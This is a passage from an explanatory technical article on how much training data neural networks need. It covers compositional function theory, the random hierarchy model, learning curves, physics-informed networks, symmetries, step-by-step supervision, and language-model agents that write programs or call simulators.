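where t is the number of inputs to the part that is hardest to learn. The total number of inputs no longer appears in the exponent. Halving the squared error multiplies the number of examples by 2^(1 + t/(2β)):

| Inputs to the hardest part | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 64 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 2,048 | 64 |

The column for β = 1 covers Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For a general Lipschitz function of 20 inputs, each halving of the error takes 2,048 times as much data. If the function combines the same 20 inputs in pairs, each halving takes only four times as much.

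This is because each example contains information about every part. Suppose one part depends on only two of the 20 inputs and has a bump that covers a tenth of the range of each. About 1% of random examples fall in that region, whatever their other 18 inputs are, so about ten of every 1,000 examples help to locate the bump. If the bump instead depended on all 20 inputs and covered a tenth of the range of each, only one example in 10²⁰ would fall in it.

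A courier's price formula shows how to find the hardest part. Multiplying length, width and height is easy despite the three inputs, because a product is extremely smooth. Taking the larger of two weights is a Lipschitz function of two inputs. If the price also rises steadily with weight and distance, each halving of the error takes four times the data, compared with 11.3 times for a general Lipschitz function of five inputs. If the price jumps from one weight band to the next, the theorem does not apply.

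Rough steps late in the calculation also make earlier ones harder to learn. A square root is infinitely steep at zero, so its smoothness β is only ½. If the formula ends with a square root, an earlier Lipschitz part with two inputs counts as having β = ½ instead of 1, and each halving takes eight times the data instead of four times.

Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no other method can do substantially better on these functions, and that some older methods do much worse. Wavelets, which add up small waves of fixed shapes, can't exploit the structure even when the target depends only on the sum of its inputs. For a Lipschitz function of the sum of 20 inputs, wavelets need at least 2,048 times as much data for each halving, while the rate for a deep network implies 2.8 times as much.

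This result concerns the average error, so it doesn't contradict the theory-to-practice gap. A computer can add the tents in the spike formula two at a time, so the spike consists of parts with one or two inputs. If the spike is no higher than it is wide, none of these parts is steep. Knowing that the target consists of such parts therefore isn't enough to remove the curse of dimensionality from the worst error.

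The theorem also ignores constants, which may be enormous for a function with millions of steps. Schmidt-Hieber suggests that large constants could explain why deep learning tends to beat other methods only when data are plentiful. Finally, the theorem assumes that training finds a network that fits the examples almost as well as possible, so it doesn't apply to ciphers.

### Networks with more parameters than examples

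Schmidt-Hieber's networks have few non-zero parameters, whereas engineers usually train networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) showed that these fully connected networks can also reach the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier proof used a wider network than necessary, and implied that halving the squared error for a Lipschitz function of two inputs would take eight times the data. Tang's narrower network reduces this to four times.

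Both results still limit the number of parameters, because the usual estimation error is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, n. Many modern networks have more parameters than examples, and the theory then guarantees nothing. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of the parameters instead. It measures size by taking the square root of the sum of the squared parameters in each layer, with a small adjustment for constants, and multiplying the results across layers. If K is the largest product allowed, the approximation error shrinks as K^(−γ), where γ depends on the parts of the target, and the estimation error is about K/√n. The best K balances these two errors, and the network can be any width.

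The guarantee again depends on the number of inputs to each part, but it is much weaker. For a single Lipschitz function of two inputs, the new formula gives an error of n^(−1/8), so halving the error takes 256 times the data, compared with four times in the older theory. Large networks may need less than this, because Huang and colleagues have proved only that the error is no worse than the formula gives. They don't know whether a better proof would match the older rate. Their theorem also assumes that training finds the best network within the limit.

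### The random hierarchy model

Physicists and computer scientists have also invented simple sources of data to measure how many examples networks need. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model. A label expands into a short sequence of symbols, each of these expands into another short sequence, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the symbols at the last level and has to recover the label.

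A catalogue of machines could work in the same way. The label "pump" stands for two sub-assemblies, which the designer can choose in m ways. Each sub-assembly stands for two components, again with m choices. The input is the list of the smallest parts. If each expansion produces s pieces, the input has s^L symbols after L expansions.

Researchers expect a deep network to need about m^L examples and a shallow one about m^(s^L). With two pieces and four choices at each expansion, ignoring constants, this gives:

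| Levels | Symbols in the input | Examples, deep network | Examples, shallow network |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4.3 billion |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

In this case, the number of examples the deep network needs is the square of the input length, while the number the shallow network needs grows exponentially. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes these two formulas as conjectures based on experiments and informal arguments.

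The deep network benefits from interchangeable parts. If two pairs of components can both make up the same sub-assembly, the two pairs appear equally often with any given label. A network can detect this, treat the pairs as equivalent, and repeat the process one level up. This works only because the smallest parts are statistically related to the label. In parity they are not, and *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models* notes that without such a condition, a hierarchical function may be hard even for deep networks to learn. The random hierarchy model is therefore more like a staircase function than a cipher.

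It is harder to say how closely real data follow the model. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* proposes the model as a rough way to estimate how many examples standard benchmarks require. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) used a similar model to study diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The theory predicted a sudden change at some point in this process, and experiments on images and text confirmed it. This is evidence of hierarchy in natural data, but it does not show how many examples modelling an engineered system would take.

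### Learning curves and intrinsic dimension

Engineers can measure the cost of accuracy directly by training on larger and larger sets and recording the test error. The result is a learning curve, and it often follows a power law,

error ≈ C·n^(−γ),

at least over part of its range. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/γ) times the data. For Huang and Stuart's water-seepage surrogate, where each halving takes about ten times the data, γ is about 0.3, and reducing the error to a quarter would take about a hundred times the data. Language models also improve roughly as a power of the amount of training text, which is one reason why developers use so much of it.

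The power-law fall in error can also level off. Transolver's error on cars, for example, barely fell after the first 40 simulations. When this happens, the remaining error may come from an unsuitable network, poor training or missing information, and running more simulations is unlikely to help much.

γ depends partly on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent quantities needed to specify a typical input. A black-and-white picture of a beam's cross-section may have 400 pixels, but if every beam is a solid rectangle in the same position, only the width and depth vary. The pictures then occupy a two-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pictures. Tang notes that several theorems show networks avoiding the curse of dimensionality on such surfaces. If these two dimensions determine the rate for a Lipschitz function, halving the squared error takes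 four times as much data, compared with about 10⁶⁰ times as much if all 400 pixels could vary freely.

The racing wings fit this explanation. A surrogate takes the coordinates of thousands of points as input, but for a given cross-section and height, only five continuous dimensions varied. That may be partly why a few hundred simulations were enough to predict lift and drag accurately. But a low intrinsic dimension helps only on the surface that the examples cover, and a wing with a new cross-section lies off that surface.

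Researchers can't determine the intrinsic dimension from a learning curve alone, because smoothness also affects the slope. In the statistical formula, a squared error that falls as n^(−1/2) could come from a function with two inputs and β = 1, or from one with 20 inputs and β = 10. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to change the number of quantities that vary while keeping the function equally smooth.

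Intrinsic dimension also helps less with many designed systems than with physical shapes. In a payroll record, salary, hours, overtime, pension rate, tax code and dozens of other fields can vary almost independently, so the records don't lie on a low-dimensional surface. To learn payroll from a reasonable number of examples, a network has to rely on the small parts of the calculation instead.

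## What can take the place of training data?

Artificial tables, invented CAD parts and surrogates borrowed from another simulator all replace scarce examples with other examples. Engineers usually also know something about the system itself, such as an equation it obeys, a change that doesn't affect its output, or the steps of its calculation. This knowledge rules out wrong answers directly, so a model can learn from fewer examples and sometimes from none.

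### Known equations

For the steel bar, beam theory gives the curvature at a distance x from the wall as F(L − x)/(EI). Suppose a network takes x as its input and returns the drop w(x) at that point. Training can then minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (w(xᵢ) − wᵢ)² + (λ/m) Σⱼ (w″(xⱼ) − F(L − xⱼ)/(EI))² + w(0)² + w′(0)².

The first term is the usual error on n measurements wᵢ. The second is the equation error, which compares the network's curvature w″ with the correct curvature at m chosen points, and λ sets the weight of this error. The last two terms require the bar to have no drop and no slope at the wall. Researchers call a network trained this way a physics-informed neural network.

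Only one function, w(x) = Fx²(3L − x)/(6EI), makes the last three terms zero along the whole bar, so the network could in principle learn it without any measurements. The m points don't need simulation either, because the program calculates w″ from the network.

In practice, such networks often failed on equations that students solve by hand. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested the convection equation,

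∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

which describes a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape. They started with a sine wave on a ring, so the exact solution is sin(x − βt). They also tested a reaction–diffusion equation, in which a substance spreads at a rate ν while it grows. These are some of the relative errors, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere scores 100%:

| Problem | Ordinary training | Training in stages |
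|---|---:|---:|
| Convection, β = 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| Convection, β = 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| Convection, β = 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |
| Reaction–diffusion, ν = 2 | 50.7% | 1.2% |
| Reaction–diffusion, ν = 5 | 93.5% | 2.4% |

For convection, the first stage used a slow wave, and later stages gradually raised β. For reaction–diffusion, the network learned one short time interval after another. The network's design stayed the same, so the network had already been large enough, and approximation error can't explain the failures. Krishnapriyan and colleagues blamed optimisation, because the equation term made the error a much more rugged function of the parameters.

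### Three explanations for the failures

*FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler cause. Networks usually store numbers in 32 bits, which can't represent a relative change much smaller than 10⁻⁷. The standard training program stops when its progress falls below about that size, so rounding can make it stop too soon. With 64-bit numbers, the average error for convection at β = 50 fell from 69% to 0.6%. When the researchers switched a failed network to 64 bits and resumed training, it reached the solution without first getting worse, which is evidence against a barrier between the wrong answer and the right one.

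The remedy is less reliable than the title suggests. In *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, He and Yuan (2026) repeated the test from five random starts with their own training schedule. With 32 bits, the errors were between 80% and 101%. With 64 bits, they were 4.5%, 5.2%, 7.7%, 8.0% and 74%. He and Yuan counted only errors below 5% as successes, so they reported an improvement from none to one out of five. That count understates the improvement, but all five errors were still well above the 0.7% that Xu and colleagues reported on the same measure.

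A third explanation is overfitting. The function that is zero everywhere also satisfies the convection equation. A network's output can therefore match the sine wave at the start, drop to zero almost at once, and violate the equation only during the drop. If the training program checks few points in that brief interval, it may find almost no error. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, plotted the equation error of failed networks, which was small at the checked points and large between them. They also showed that a 64-bit network failed on a wave equation when the training program checked only 144 points, although Xu and colleagues had succeeded with 10,201.

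Andersen and Matsubara's remedy penalises the slope of the equation error at each point as well as its size, which keeps the error small nearby. Combined with 64-bit numbers, it cut the convection error to about 0.0005% with 800 points, compared with 0.7% for Xu and colleagues' method with 10,403 points. Numerical precision still matters for some equations. On one that describes sharp boundaries between two materials, the error stayed high both at the checked points and elsewhere, and 64-bit numbers fixed it. The failures therefore seem to have at least two causes, estimation error and optimisation error.

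Vibrating beams remain difficult for physics-informed networks because the beam equation contains a fourth derivative, and differentiating a deep network four times magnifies rounding errors. In *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026) modelled a steel tuning-fork prong, 122 mm long and fixed at one end. The typical error of an ordinary physics-informed network was about 100%, even with 64-bit numbers and a curvature-based training method. Replacing it with a single layer of neurons, each of which applies an S-shaped function to a polynomial, reduced the error to 0.00005% for the lowest note. For the next two notes, the new design worked only with both 64-bit numbers and the curvature-based method.

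The same researchers also combined the wave equation with 136 values from a conventional simulation to predict the sound pressure in a crucible of molten metal at 475 kilohertz, where the waves are only about 3 mm long. Their network had an error of around 1%, while five other designs typically failed.

These successes don't make the networks good replacements for solvers. A conventional program computed the reference solution for another of Morrow and colleagues' tests in 0.1 seconds. The networks also need an equation that is known and correct. A network that learns from the averaged equations of airflow inherits the turbulence model's errors, and some systems, such as a payroll, aren't described by any differential equation. *NewPINNs* (Chandran, Makki and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the solver in the training process. The network outputs a state of the system, the solver advances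 it, and training reduces the difference between the two states, so the solver handles the physics and the boundary conditions.

### Known symmetries

A courier calculates a parcel's volumetric weight from its three dimensions, and their order doesn't affect the result. Three dimensions can be listed in six orders, so one parcel supplies the answer for six inputs. A program can use this by always listing the sides from longest to shortest, or by adding all six versions to the training data.

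Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved how much it helps to build in the changes to the input that leave the answer the same. Their result is for kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new case and the known ones. If there are a finite number of such changes, building them in effectively multiplies the number of examples by that number. With six such changes, 1,000 parcels act like 6,000. At the best possible rate for a Lipschitz function of three inputs, the extra examples would roughly halve the squared error.

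When a change can be of any size, as a rotation can, the theorem also reduces the number of dimensions. The wind force on a round chimney depends on the wind's speed but not its direction, so a model that builds this in needs one fewer input.

Building a symmetry into a model can, in theory, greatly reduce the data it needs. Ten identical machines can be listed in 3,628,800 orders without changing their total output, so the data needed could fall by up to that factor. But *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the gain approaches the full factor only as the number of examples grows large. Small symmetries also do little to offset the curse of dimensionality. A car's drag in a head wind is the same for its mirror image, which doubles the data, but for a general Lipschitz function of ten inputs, twice the data cuts the squared error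 by only 11%.

Aguilar and colleagues measured the clearest gain on a sine wave, where building in the periodicity almost eliminated the error outside the training range. That test was unusually favourable, because with periodicity built in, everything learned from one period applied to all the others.

Building an incorrect symmetry into a program causes errors that more data can't correct. Suppose the courier adds a charge for parcels more than a metre tall. A program that ignores the order of the dimensions can't tell a tall parcel from a long one, so it can't apply the charge correctly. Many designed systems also have few symmetries to use. Swapping the values of an employee's salary and pension rate, for example, would change the result. Even for photographs, where moving an object rarely changes what it is, Danhofer and colleagues attribute the success of the usual networks mainly to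 neurons that each take input from a small patch of the image, rather than to this symmetry.

### Showing the steps

Parity is nearly impossible to learn from the final answer alone when many inputs matter, but it becomes easy if the records include the steps. For the panel of 30 switches, 15 of which control the light, each record could also show what the light would do if only the first switch counted, then only the first two, and so on. Each of these values depends only on the previous value and the position of the next switch, so a learner can represent each step with a table of at most four rows.

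Fifty random records would have a more than 99.99% chance of containing every combination that can occur at every step. Without the values from each step, gradient descent needs many millions of records. These values help so much because they replace one function of 30 inputs with 30 functions of two inputs, each of which the learner can check separately.

Danhofer and colleagues generalise this to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function is learnable if there is a training set for each small step in one way of computing it. This includes ciphers, whose security relies on keeping the intermediate values hidden. They point out that their result is effectively equivalent to one that Eran Malach proved in 2023. Malach showed that for every such function there is some dataset from which even a very simple next-token predictor can learn it. Language models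 may benefit in the same way, because their training text contains worked solutions as well as answers. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that writing out a chain of reasoning helps these models because it splits a problem into learnable steps.

A payslip records intermediate steps such as gross pay, pension contributions and taxable pay, so a model can learn the tax from taxable pay and the tax code instead of from dozens of fields. Few systems keep such complete records. A database of car simulations, for example, gives the pressure on each body but no series of simple steps that leads to it. Small errors can also accumulate when a model runs the steps in sequence. And an engineer who knows a system well enough to record every step can often just write the program. The method is most useful when the steps are recorded but nobody knows the rules any more, as with the logs of some old systems.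 It is still unclear how many of the steps a model needs to be trained on.

### A benchmark that hides the steps

Networks may be able to find the steps themselves. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann, 2026) tests this with a benchmark. A program builds functions from small parts, most of which take two inputs, and records how the parts connect. The network is given only each function's inputs and slightly noisy outputs. In the main tests, each function had eight inputs, and the network was given between 512 and 32,768 examples.

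Networks whose connections followed the hidden diagram learned from far fewer examples than ordinary, fully connected networks. Existing methods for removing unnecessary connections recovered only part of the difference. Ordinary training therefore misses much of the advantage that the theory of small parts predicts.

This seems to conflict with Michaud and colleagues' finding that networks built to match a formula did only slightly better than ordinary ones. One possible reason is that Michaud and colleagues used examples without noise, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured how quickly networks learn from limited, noisy data.

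Zhou and colleagues then developed a network that learns its own connections. Each neuron has a position in a three-dimensional space, and training adjusts the positions along with the weights. If two neurons in neighbouring layers are a distance r apart, the network uses the weight

W · σ(R² − r²) if r is less than R, and 0 otherwise,

where W is an ordinary weight, σ is an S-shaped function and R is a fixed radius. Neurons that work well together move closer, and those that interfere with each other move apart until the connection disappears.

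The researchers summarised each learning curve by the area under it, so a smaller area means the network learned from fewer examples. Compared with an ordinary network, the new one reduced the area by 20% for a tree that combines its inputs in pairs, by 56% for a set of independent parts, and by an average of 27% for 32 randomly generated diagrams. For the tree, the reduction was about half the improvement that came from knowing the whole diagram.

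The ordinary network did better when a single part used all the inputs, as expected if the new design is biased towards small parts. Adding 24 irrelevant inputs reversed that result, because the new network could disconnect them. The new network also beat the ordinary one on 16 of 17 tasks in predicting the motion of simulated robots and other systems. Its advantage was less consistent for robots with many joints, whose movements affect one another.

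The functions in the benchmark are smooth and much smaller than real software, and the researchers chose parts whose effects a learner can detect. The results are encouraging for systems that resemble staircases but give no reason to expect networks to discover the steps of a cipher.

### Writing the program instead

A general model can write a function as a program instead of fitting it to data. If a tax rule applies to one person in a million, a fitted network would need about ten million random records to get ten examples of it. A language model that has the text of the law can write the rule in a line of code. The model needed an enormous amount of training data to learn to program, but it needs almost none for this particular tax.

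When nobody has a formula for the answer, the model can call a solver. In *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026), language models design metal parts from a description of the supports, forces and available space. One agent plans the part, and another writes the CAD program. A finite-element solver then calculates the stresses, and the agents revise the design for up to ten rounds. The goal is a light part with a safety factor between 2 and 5. The safety factor is the stress at which the metal would permanently deform divided by the highest stress in the part.

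The agents reached the target range with 49 of 83 designs (59%) when they had the solver's results, but with 6 of 27 (22%) when they could judge the part only by its appearance. Most of the rest were too strong, which suggests that the models added material because they had no measure of how much was enough. The models came from late 2025 and had no training specific to this task.

The agents most often failed by producing parts that extended outside the permitted space or consisted of disconnected pieces. Topology optimisation, a conventional method that removes material where stresses are low, solved the same problems in about 19 seconds, while a single round of the agents took 29 seconds. But topology optimisation produces a mesh that an engineer must redraw before editing, while the agents produce an editable CAD program.

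The gain was larger in Sharma and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Brainfuck. GPT-5.4 initially solved about a third of the problems, and nearly all of them once it could write programs to generate the Brainfuck code. That agent was newer, and an interpreter could check its answers completely, while a stress calculation checks only one of the many things that make a part good.

### What programs and solvers still need

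The first requirement is a correct specification. Suppose an agent designs a bracket for 1,000 newtons with a safety factor of 2.5, but the real load is 3,000 newtons. The stress triples, the safety factor falls to 0.83, and the bracket bends permanently, although every calculation was right. Old software often has no written specification, so someone has to work out the rules from the code or its users.

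The simulator must also exist and be fast enough. Ten rounds of search with Google's Borg simulator would take between 10 and 180 hours. A surrogate can speed up the search, with the simulator run only on the final candidates, but the surrogate itself needs training data.

Finally, an automatic check can suffer from the same shortage of examples as a fitted model. If a program is wrong for a fraction ε of cases, the chance that n random tests all miss the mistake is

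(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a tax rule applies to one person in a million, testing a payroll program on 10,000 random payslips would miss a mistake in that rule 99% of the time. A tester who has read the law can find the mistake with one well-chosen case. Knowing the rules therefore helps in checking a program as well as in writing it.

Some quantities can't be calculated from known rules or a simulator. The resale price of a car, for example, depends on what buyers will pay, so a dealer predicting it still has to fit a model to past sales.
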